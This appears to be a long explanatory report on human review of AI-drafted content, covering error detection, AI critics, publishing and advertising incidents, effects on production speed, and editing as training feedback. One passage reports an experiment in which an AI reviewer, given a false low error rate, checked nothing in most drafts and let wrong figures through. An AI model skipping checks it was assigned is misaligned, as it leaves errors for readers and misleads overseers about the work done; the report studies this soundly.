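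The results for translation are more encouraging. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that human editing reduced the overall number of errors in translations, whether the first version was good or poor. Translation editors, like Zhou's transcriptionists, can compare the draft with a source.

### Test errors, source checks and second readers

An organisation can measure its detection rate by planting errors. The retailer could add 20 false descriptions to an editor's normal queue and count how many she rejects. To measure false rejections, it would also need to include descriptions it knows are correct. It would need a reliable way to keep the false ones off the website. Planted errors may also help the editor stay alert, since she would see faulty drafts more often.

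Twenty planted errors would give only a rough estimate of the editor's detection rate. If she catches 14, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers and judged that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. An editor might notice the awkward transition rather than the error. Real mistakes from the retailer's own log are probably the best test items, though they leave out the kinds that its editors have never caught.

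Requiring a source check makes it harder to approve a draft just because it reads well. The editor has to mark the line of the product record that supports each factual claim. She can't do this for the jacket, because "waterproof" doesn't appear in the record. Vels at IO+ found her mistake the same way, by looking up each startup. The check won't catch an error in the record itself. It also takes time, which is one reason to limit it to claims that could do harm.

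A second reader helps most when she misses different errors from the first. If each of two readers misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. Of 50 faulty descriptions, four or five would go out instead of 15. In practice their misses are related, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Either reader may also be less careful if she knows that a colleague has already approved the draft or will check it after her.

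If the two editors work separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 faulty descriptions, the other finds 28, and 21 are on both lists. The first editor found 21 of the second's 28, or 75%, which suggests that her 30 are about 75% of a total of 40. Together they found 37, so about three remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is too low when both editors overlook the same kinds of error, as they may with omissions.

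### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads a draft and lists possible errors for a person to consider. Most of the recent tests use scientific papers, which are longer and more technical than product descriptions but let testers plant many kinds of error.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The models caught nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler. In runs from March and June 2026, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Newer models may do better.

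Different systems caught different errors, and together they found 93. Running the same model three times did not find more. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This kind of critic may therefore be weakest at catching omissions, which human reviewers also need help with.

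Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so more than 400 may have had nothing to do with the planted errors. Some of these may point to real faults in the original papers, and others may be wrong. The eleven systems in his results made over 3,600 comments in total, many presumably duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them to benefit from the pooled 93. Litvak also tested no human reviewers, so the scores don't show whether a critic would beat a careful editor. He used another model to match comments to planted errors and only spot-checked the results.

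*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The systems generally caught more of the severe errors than the subtle ones. The stronger systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. An organisation that buys an AI reviewer should test that product on its own material.

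*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms by having researchers examine all 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on AI. They confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It raised about one false alarm per paper, which seems bearable, but these papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes, so the checker had plenty to find.

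The same kind of tool could be much more annoying when errors are rarer. Suppose a critic catches 60% of faulty product descriptions and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 with ten faulty descriptions, it raises six correct flags and about 30 false ones. An editor who finds that five in six flags are wrong may start to dismiss them all, while one who trusts the critic too much may change accurate text, much as the inexperienced readers accepted false aneurysm marks.

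The best evidence that a person and an AI critic can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Sánchez describes. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers detected 80.5% of cancers and the standard readers 73.8%, counting cancers found between screening rounds as missed. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the AI-supported readers found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But the radiologists were looking for one disease in standard images, while an editor has to watch for any kind of false claim.

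In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, access to GPT-4 did not significantly change doctors' scores. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors who had a better answer available did not necessarily use it, so a retailer should measure the quality of what its editors release with a critic's help rather than rely on the critic's own score.

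The timing of the critic's comments also matters. They can add to what the editor found if she has already read the draft and formed her own view, but she may hardly read it if she sees "no problems found" first. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI system, though this proposal is untested.

In the retailer's batch with ten faulty descriptions, a critic that catches 60% leaves four for the editor to find. If she acts on every correct flag and still catches 40% of the rest, two or three errors go out instead of the six she would miss without the critic. If she stops reading the drafts that the critic passes, all four go out, which is still fewer than under complacent review without a critic but more than the three that attentive editors would miss on their own.

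## What review does for brand safety

In advertising, *brand safety* concerns where an advertisement appears rather than what it contains. Automated systems choose the page or video for much online advertising, so a soft drink company's advertisement can appear beside a video that promotes terrorism. *FAQ on brand safety*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, defines the term as the practices and tools that keep advertisements away from content that could harm a brand's reputation, such as hate speech, adult material and misinformation. EMARKETER distinguishes this from *brand suitability*, which varies by brand. For example, a fast-food chain may accept surroundings that a maker of luxury watches would refuse.

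Marketers now also use "brand safety" for content that carries a brand's own name. Fisher's *Brand Safety 2026* lists accuracy and authenticity as risks alongside placement. The marketers in Digiday's *Generative AI sparks brand safety concerns marketers know all too well* worry about spoofs and fake advertisements, which anyone with an image generator can make.

Review before release can help with only some of this. An editor at the outdoor retailer can correct its product pages, but she doesn't choose the videos that appear beside its advertisements, and she doesn't see the fake advertisements that strangers make with its logo before they run.

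### Four ways content can harm a brand

Content that an organisation publishes itself can harm its brand in at least four ways, and a reviewer needs different information to notice each.

| Harm | Example at the retailer | What a reviewer needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "Waterproof" for a jacket that is only water-resistant | Usually the product record or another source |
| Unlawful or offensive content | A paragraph copied from a competitor, or a joke about avalanches in an advertisement for ski wear | Often only the item for offence, but usually outside evidence or legal advice for unlawful content |
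| Departure from the brand's voice | Slang in the description of a climbing harness | The item and a good knowledge of the house style |
| Public dislike of AI use as such | Customers object that a model writes the catalogue | Knowledge of the audience, since the item itself may be faultless |

Some faults are obvious to anyone who reads an item to the end, without checking anything else. *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of scandals and mistakes (Tobitt, 2026), includes a Facebook post by the British local news brand Bristol Live that ended with a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines.

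False quotations and copied text can look normal to an editor. In April 2026 The New York Times quoted Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats". The words came from an AI-generated summary of his views, and an editor would have had to look up the speech to discover that. A freelance reviewer for the same newspaper used an AI tool that put material from a Guardian book review into his draft, and a reader noticed the resemblance.

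Whether AI use is a fault depends partly on what the brand has promised. The Financial Times forbids AI in the writing process, so in August 2026 it added a note to a column that its author had used AI to condense. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it was his genuine opinion. An editor could not have told from the two columns alone which newspaper would object.

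### Recognising harm before release

Review protects a brand if the reviewer can recognise a harmful item before release, she has the authority to stop it, and stopping it spares the organisation a loss of reputation. Any of these conditions can fail, but all three hold for the jacket. The editor has the product record, she can change the word, and the retailer avoids complaints and perhaps a ruling from the Advertising Standards Authority.

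In a test that began in November 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 financial explainers drafted by AI. Editors outlined every one, then expanded and edited the drafts. After someone pointed out factual errors in one story, the team audited the whole set, and CNET issued corrections on 41 (53%). In a statement quoted by Tobitt, the editor-in-chief said that a small number needed substantial correction, while others had faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. CNET's staff could therefore recognise the errors, but they found them only in the audit after publication. The AI tool is long out of date, but the editors missed errors much as the doctors did when they edited AI-drafted messages.

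Coca-Cola's "Classic" campaign of April 2025 showed passages from literature that mention the drink. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered Coca-Cola ad campaign mistakenly invented a book*, reports that the campaign presented *Extreme Metaphors* as a book by the novelist J. G. Ballard. It is actually a collection of interviews with him, published three years after his death. The advertisement used something Ballard had said in French, as translated by Dan O'Hara, one of the book's editors. It also misspelt Shanghai, where Ballard was born.

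The agency VML said it had used AI in its initial research to find books that mention the brand, and that people had then checked the facts by hand. If so, they missed an on-screen spelling mistake and an error they could have caught by reading the book's subtitle, *Selected Interviews with J. G. Ballard*. O'Hara recognised the passage because he had typed it himself, an advantage few reviewers have.

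Editing can make a harmful item harder to recognise. In September 2026 the magazine Science removed an article after discovering that its author had impersonated Caroline Williams, a real freelance journalist, and apparently used AI to write it. The real Williams later saw the first draft, which she called "dry, clunky and badly written", and said several rounds of editing had made it publishable. Science found no specific errors in the story, although two of its quotations had already appeared elsewhere. The main problem was the author's false identity, and the magazine's managing news editor said editors would now need to speak to writers by phone and video.

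### Authority that nobody uses

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelance writer had used AI to prepare it for King Features, a company that supplies ready-made material to newspapers. The Sun-Times said the section containing the list went into the paper "without review from our editorial team". Its editors presumably could have rejected the list if they had reviewed it. King Features had a strict policy against AI-generated content, and the writer had not disclosed that he used AI. The Sun-Times then changed its policies to require licensed material to meet its editorial standards.

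A rule requiring review doesn't guarantee that staff will follow it. The Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box that got an author's prizes and books wrong. The newspaper's procedures always required human approval, but it admitted that staff had not done the check properly.

In Belgium, the publisher of Elle and Marie Claire tested AI-generated articles under the names of invented journalists. An executive told the broadcaster VRT that no editor had reviewed them. The articles now carry a notice that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. Unless staff have since done so, the notice is false and gives readers a second reason to distrust the brand.

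### Coca-Cola's holiday advertisements

People were heavily involved in making Coca-Cola's AI-generated holiday advertisements. In 2024 the company released AI-generated versions of its 1995 commercial "Holidays Are Coming". Nolan reports that social media users called one of them "soulless". Coca-Cola made another AI-generated holiday advertisement the next year. In *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), the company's head of generative AI, Pratik Thakar, said that the makers had controlled every cinematic detail and that creative direction would always be "human-led". According to El Periódico's *Los artistas plásticos están jodidos* (2026), the company said that up to 100 people had worked on the advertisement.

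The criticism continued, and Creative Bloq's *What brands can learn from Coca-Cola's terrible AI Christmas ad* describes the comments on the company's social media as almost entirely negative. Some critics pointed to inconsistencies in the film, which a reviewer could have caught. According to El Periódico, a deeper reason for the criticism is the fear that AI will eliminate creative jobs. Editing the film could not have answered that objection.

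Yet viewers in System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* gave the 2025 film 5.9 stars, the highest possible score. System1 sells advertisement tests that predict commercial results from viewers' emotions. Only a few viewers in the test criticised the use of AI, and most enjoyed the animals and the trucks.

Both reactions can be genuine. Viewers in a test mainly judge what is on the screen, and System1 thinks Coca-Cola is wise not to mention AI in the advertisement. The online critics also judged how the company made it. A reviewer who sees only the finished advertisement is in much the same position as the test viewers, so she could approve it for good reasons and still not foresee the objections.

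The high score doesn't rule out harm to the brand. The trade publication MediaPost noted that viewers of the 2024 version, which also scored 5.9, may have been nostalgic for the original or may not have noticed that the film was new. Some groups also rated the 2025 film much lower than the average. According to Sostav's *Нейросеть — похититель Рождества*, a Russian article on AI in holiday advertising, Generation Z men gave it 2.2 stars and Generation Z women 2.5.

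Coca-Cola's 2026 campaign, "Enjoy Joy", shows friends and family together. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a change of direction after the backlash, and *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (Reason Why, 2026) also reports that the company gave up AI for its Christmas advertisement. But Sostav mentions an AI-made Coca-Cola film from 2026 that scored 5.7 stars in Britain, so the company may not have dropped AI everywhere. The order of events also doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change.

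Stopping the 2025 film would have spared Coca-Cola a round of criticism, but the company would also have lost an advertisement that most test viewers liked. Food Dive quotes a Coca-Cola executive, Islam ElDessouky, who dismissed the criticism as "noise" and said that AI was bringing business results. Whether he was right is a commercial question, which a company would do better to settle before production than to leave to whoever reviews the finished film.

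McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas advertisement in December 2025, and here a reviewer might have helped more. Thubron's *Watch the AI-generated Christmas ad McDonald's pulled after massive backlash* describes distorted faces in the background and bodies that blend into themselves. The production company's chief executive said that ten people had worked on it full-time for five weeks, which drew more mockery. Ksenia Darchia, a brand strategist, argues in Sostav that the real problem was the idea of Christmas as a terrible time, which clashed with what people expect from holiday advertising. An attentive reviewer could have raised both the faces and the idea. We can't tell from the withdrawal alone how much of the anger was about the faces, the idea or the use of AI itself.

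Consumers don't reject every use of AI in marketing. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) contrasts the 2025 film with Create Real Magic, a 2023 Coca-Cola AI platform that people enjoyed. The researchers, Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, advise advertisers to match their use of AI to the advertisement's intent and theme. This advice is for campaign planners, since a reviewer at the end of the process can do little about a mismatch.

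### Consumer attitudes and labels

Half of American consumers would prefer to do business with brands that don't use generative AI in consumer-facing messages, advertising and content, according to Gartner's *Marketing Survey Finds 50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026). Gartner, a research and advisory company, also describes an October 2025 survey of 1,539 US consumers, in which 68% said they frequently wonder whether the content they see is real. Gartner doesn't clearly state whether the 50% figure comes from the same survey. If it does, and the sample was random, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

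The 50% is a stated preference, and people may buy differently when the brand that uses AI is cheaper or makes the jacket they want. The figure also doesn't show whether the other half favour AI or don't care. It is limited as evidence about review because, by Gartner's definition, a retailer whose editor corrects every AI draft still uses generative AI in its content. Better review would therefore not make it a brand of the kind these consumers say they prefer.

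A brand can also tell people how it uses AI. In January 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, released a voluntary framework that recommends disclosures to consumers, backed by machine-readable data. EMARKETER cites IAB research in which 73% of Generation Z and millennial respondents said that clear disclosure would either increase their likelihood of buying or leave it unchanged. Because the figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show whether labels help on balance, and a label may put off many of the remaining 27%.

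Some publishers take responsibility for AI-assisted content without telling readers whether a person checked the facts. EMARKETER's article, for example, ends with a statement that the firm used generative AI tools to prepare it and stands behind its accuracy.

Editing can improve a product description, while a label such as "written with AI, checked by an editor" can change how shoppers see it even if the words stay the same. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly show each shopper one of three descriptions of a jacket: an unedited AI draft, the same draft after editing, or a description by a copywriter. They could also vary the label at random, so that some shoppers see none, some learn only that AI wrote the text, and others learn that an editor checked it too. If mentioning an editor raised trust in the unedited draft as much as in the edited one, retailers could gain just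 as much from the label without editing carefully.

According to Sostav, the research company Kantar analysed hundreds of advertisements and found that branding was weaker on average in those made with generative AI. Advertisements with noticeable traces of AI also did worse on recognition. Reviewers can have such traces removed, but this might not raise recognition much, because the companies that leave them in may also spend less on their advertising or plan it less carefully.

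### Why incident lists cannot measure review

Tobitt's list is useful for learning how review fails, but it can't show how often review succeeds. If an editor changes "waterproof" before the page goes live, there is no incident to report. Most organisations have little reason to publicise errors they prevented, but a few of these errors are on the list because editors chose to talk about them. The Mississippi Free Press pulled three planned columns after noticing signs of fake authors, and The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue when its editors realised that several commissioned articles were probably AI-generated.

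The list also doesn't show how many items each organisation published. Suppose one publisher reviews all its AI-assisted articles and releases 20,000 a year, and four of them cause a scandal. Another releases 500 a year without review, and one causes a scandal. A list would show four incidents with review and one without, although the rate is one in 5,000 at the first publisher and one in 500 at the second. Even the rates might mislead, since the first publisher may use AI only for easy subjects, and journalists may watch one publisher more closely than the other.

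CNET is a rare case where the total is known. Its residual error rate was at least 53%, since the audit may have missed some errors. Neither this figure nor the 41% for newspaper articles that software had labelled AI-generated shows how many errors editors had already fixed. No one knows how many stories by CNET's own writers would have needed correction after an equally thorough audit.

The retailer could make a fairer comparison using its own routing rule, under which an editor reads a random one in twenty of the low-risk drafts. Over a year she would read 360 and leave 6,840 unread. If 1% of the unread descriptions led to a complaint, there would be about 68 complaints. The 360 she read would lead to three or four if her review made no difference and about two if it halved the rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual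 5% significance level, the retailer would need about 4,700 descriptions in each group. That would take about 16 months even if editors read half of all the low-risk drafts.

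## What review does to production speed

At 15 minutes each, reading the 4,700 descriptions in that comparison would take an editor about 1,175 hours, or seven months of full-time work. Claims about the time that generative AI saves often leave such work out, partly because "speed" can refer to several things:

- *Drafting time* is how long it takes to get a first draft.
- *Total working time* is all the time people spend per released item, including time spent on drafts they throw away.
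- *Waiting time* is how long an item sits untouched between one person's work and the next.
- *Output per day* is the number of items the organisation releases.

A tool can improve drafting time, total working time or time to publication and leave the others unchanged or worse. If a model drafts a book's jacket description in two minutes on Monday and the editor spends 15 minutes on it on Thursday, the total working time is 17 minutes, but the page goes live three days after the draft was ready.

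### The cost of discarded drafts

A simple formula gives the average working time per item when an editor either releases the AI draft, with any edits, or discards it and has someone start again:

expected time = generation + review + (probability of discarding the draft × time to write afresh)

Suppose it takes 2 minutes to prompt the model and get a draft, 15 minutes to review it and 60 minutes to write a description without AI. If the editor discards 30% of the drafts and writes those descriptions from scratch, the average time per description is 2 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 35 minutes, compared with 60 without AI. Getting a first draft takes 97% less time, but total working time falls by 42%.

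The 35-minute average combines the seven in ten descriptions that take 17 minutes with the three in ten that take 77, because someone writes those from scratch after the editor has already spent time on an unusable draft. The saving disappears when the editor discards about 72% of drafts, since 17 + 0.72 × 60 is roughly 60. If review took 30 minutes instead of 15, it would disappear at 47%. Even without a better model, the retailer could reduce the average to about 31 minutes if the editor recognised unusable drafts after three minutes.

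Even if the editor never discarded a draft, each description would still take 17 minutes, so the retailer could work at most 3.5 times as fast as before. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. An expert took 404 minutes on an average task and GPT-5 took about 4.5, but an expert then needed 109 minutes to review its output. Raters preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the rest, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If every draft is usable or takes no time to fix, it is 3.56 times as fast. Newer models should come closer to the upper figure, but they can't exceed it by much unless review gets quicker.

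The idea of having people edit machine drafts to save money predates ChatGPT. Reisenbichler, Reutterer and colleagues (2022), in *Frontiers*, used a language model to draft landing pages meant to rank well in search engines, because writing such pages by hand was slow and costly. They called their method semi-automated and showed that the model could produce unique, human-like text. This alone doesn't establish how much working time the method saves, because human-like text can still need a long edit.

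More recent claims are often about drafting time too. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool called AutoIND cut drafting time by about 97% for applications to test new drugs in people. Experts still had to check that the drafts were complete, correct the terminology and clarify the emphasis. If that work took as long as drafting without the tool, a 97% cut in drafting time would reduce the total time by less than half.

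### Time savings in clinics

Hospital record systems log when a doctor opens a message and when she sends the reply, so researchers can measure working time closely. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors in San Diego to start receiving AI-drafted replies to patients either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 doctors, who had not volunteered, served as a comparison group.

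Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. The time spent replying fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise). Before the change, doctors in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying, so the effects amount to roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying. Reading probably took longer because the doctors had to read the draft as well as the message. The system usually produced the draft within a minute of the message's arrival, so generating it took none of the doctors' working time.

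These averages include messages for which doctors ignored the draft. In a similar pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found that clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Even if using a draft had halved the time for a reply, the overall saving would have been only 10%. The pilot found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, though clinicians' scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved.

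*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several other trials in working clinics. In one, clinicians used 12% of the drafts. In another, the share rose from 17.5% to 35.8% by the follow-up, but clinicians sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 studies of messaging between patients and clinicians, including 35 on AI-drafted replies. In those 35, measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. That relief may well be worth having, since correcting a draft could be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, but a hospital can't count it as saved time. Most of the trials in clinics used GPT-4, and clinicians might use more of a current model's drafts.

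Saving drafting time does not always increase output. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians who used software that drafts consultation notes with 478 similar clinicians who did not. The users spent less time on notes per appointment, but the researchers found no change in after-hours documentation, the time taken to complete a patient's record or the number of visits per month. Appointments were as long as before, so there was probably no room for extra patients.

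### The queue for review

In publishing, faster drafting can lengthen the queue for editors. Suppose ten writers produce four drafts a day each and two editors share the reviewing. At 15 minutes per draft, the editors can review 64 drafts in an eight-hour day, more than the 40 they receive. If AI doubles each writer's output to eight drafts a day, the editors receive 80 drafts, but releases rise only from 40 to 64 and the queue grows by 16 drafts a day. After 20 working days it holds 320 drafts, and a new one waits five days for an editor.

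A faster model would only make this queue grow more quickly. The publisher could hire a third editor, which would raise the limit to 96 drafts a day. It could ask the writers to stop at 64 and spend the rest of their time checking sources, so that each draft needs less editing. Or the editors could clear all 80 by spending 12 minutes on each draft instead of 15, which is the change that could most easily happen without anyone deciding on it.

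A software company faced this problem on a larger scale. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

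| Measure | Before the goal | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

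The company recovered its overall speed mainly by merging more changes without substantive human review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and this figure later fell. For changes that received a substantive human review, the same figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

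He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. Developers finished writing the AI changes about 3% sooner, but those changes then took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They drew more comments but didn't need more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework.

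Not all of the doubling is due to AI. Developers chose when and how much to use the tools, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, which makes it a favourable case.

Lighter review did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and don't show whether the code will be harder to maintain. A publisher could just as easily run short of reviewers, but the effect on quality may differ. A software company can run automatic tests and often undo a bad change, whereas a publisher may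 correct misleading text only after a shopper has bought the wrong jacket.

### Time saved and errors missed

Skipping checks is an easy way to appear faster. Lijo, an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied with it and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved more time on what Lijo calls the *stopwatch view*, but on the *ledger view*, which tracks the work until someone uses the result, she has only left the two errors for someone else to deal with.

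He proposes measuring both the working time and the residual error rate, with and without AI. If AI saves time but lets more errors through, dividing the minutes saved per item by the increase in the error rate gives the break-even time for fixing each extra error. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per item and adds three errors per hundred items breaks even at 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, so it is worth using only if each extra error takes less than ten hours to fix.

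Lijo applies this to an experiment in which researchers gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using GPT-4 would have saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which seems unlikely for advice to a paying client.

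He also ran his own experiment with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It checked drafts of financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error, and its prompt assigned a number of minutes to each check and each missed error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked figures in every draft and let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the prompt's values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The experiment was small and can't show how human editors behave, but a company that uses an AI critic should be careful what it tells the critic about the quality of the drafts.

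### When lighter review pays

The same calculation works for a shorter review. Suppose the retailer's editors spend five minutes on each description instead of 15, and their detection rate falls from 70% to 40%. If the model gets 5% of descriptions wrong, the residual error rate rises from 1.5% to 3%. The retailer saves ten minutes per description, or about 11 hours per extra error, so it breaks even if each extra error does as much harm as losing 11 hours of editors' time. If the model gets only 1% wrong, the residual error rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the break-even point is about 56 hours. Shorter review is easier to justify when the drafts are better, even if the detection rate falls by the same amount.

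Whether shorter review saves time also depends on the kind of error it misses. Correcting a jacket's listed weight takes a few minutes. Falsely calling a jacket waterproof can lead to returns, refunds, complaints and a search for the same mistake on other pages. CNET had to audit all 77 of its AI-drafted articles after someone found errors in one. The consequences of an error in a climbing helmet's description could far outweigh 56 hours of work. The retailer would do better to shorten review only for low-risk descriptions, as its routing rule already does.

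*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for lighter editing. In this randomised experiment, experts edited abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference, and other experts decided whether to accept them. When the editors didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, yet the source made no difference to acceptance. Careful changes of style still improved an AI-written abstract's chances when the editor knew its source. The result doesn't show that the lightly edited abstracts were accurate, because acceptance is a form of approval.

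A company might also consider dropping review altogether once its model is good enough. In Lijo's mathematical model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below a threshold:

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it during review)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model is below this, someone would have to check 352 drafts carefully and find no errors. The formula assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that the reviewer's chance of finding it in any given minute stays constant. Real drafts don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a company clearly needs a period of thorough review before it can justify stopping.

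### What to time before claiming a gain

A company that wants to know whether AI has made it faster should time complete jobs, from the request to the released item, with and without AI. It needs to record:

1. the working time of everyone involved, including time spent on prompts, review, discarded drafts and rewriting;
2. the time that items spend waiting between steps;
3. the number of items released per day;
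4. the errors in released items and the time people later spend correcting them.

An organization measuring how review affects production speed should decide at random which jobs use AI, since writers might otherwise keep the difficult ones for themselves. Whoever checks the released items for errors should not know which ones AI drafted.

Timing work is more reliable than asking staff how fast they were. Lijo cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. They misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Returning developers were faster with AI in a follow-up later that year, but their earlier misjudgement is still a good reason to measure speed.

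The company also has to choose how to combine its results. Suppose AI increases the time for each of five short descriptions from 10 minutes to 12 but cuts a long buying guide from 300 minutes to 200. The average of the six percentage changes is an 11% increase, yet the total time falls from 350 minutes to 260. Lijo recommends comparing totals, because managers usually want to know how many hours they have saved.

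A short trial can mislead in either direction. METR timed 246 tasks by 16 developers, and a study of that size can reliably detect only an effect of about 25% or more. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,350 tasks. Effects can also change over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. The review queue also grew over months, so a trial of a few weeks could have missed most of the gain and most of the delay.

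## How ratings and edits become training signals

An editor who spends 15 minutes on a product description also produces information about the draft. If the retailer keeps that information, a developer may be able to train a model on it. How much the model can learn depends on how the retailer recorded her judgement.

### Six kinds of feedback on one draft

The draft that wrongly calls a jacket waterproof could receive any of these:

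| Feedback | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs-down | She disliked the draft | What was wrong and how to fix it |
| Score | 2 out of 5 | How good she thought it was | The reason, and whether a colleague's 2 means the same |
| Choice between two drafts | She picks the one with "water-resistant" | Which draft is better | By how much, and whether she would release either |
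| Edited version | "Waterproof" becomes "water-resistant" | What to change | The reason, and any faults she had no time to fix |
| Written comment | "The record has no waterproof rating" | Often the reason | Often the wording she would accept |
| Behaviour | She discards the draft | What she did with it | Whether the text was the cause |

A thumbs-down applies to the whole description. If a developer trains on it, the false claim becomes less likely, but so does the accurate sentence about the nylon shell. Over thousands of ratings, this would tend to even out because nylon shells also appear in drafts that editors liked. A single edit shows which word to change, but not why. Changing "waterproof" to "water-resistant" could reflect a rule that "waterproof" needs evidence or a general preference for modest claims.

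Comments vary in how much information they give. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, distinguish between users who give the fix, those who name the problem and those who just say the answer is wrong. For the jacket, these comments might be "write 'water-resistant'", "it isn't waterproof" and "wrong".

In one experiment, an AI model planted four kinds of error in answers to 500 difficult requests and wrote feedback on each error. Other models then revised the answers. The small model Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it. The larger Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it. The experiment shows that feedback contains information the models lacked. It doesn't show that training on the feedback would work, because revising an answer doesn't change a model's weights.

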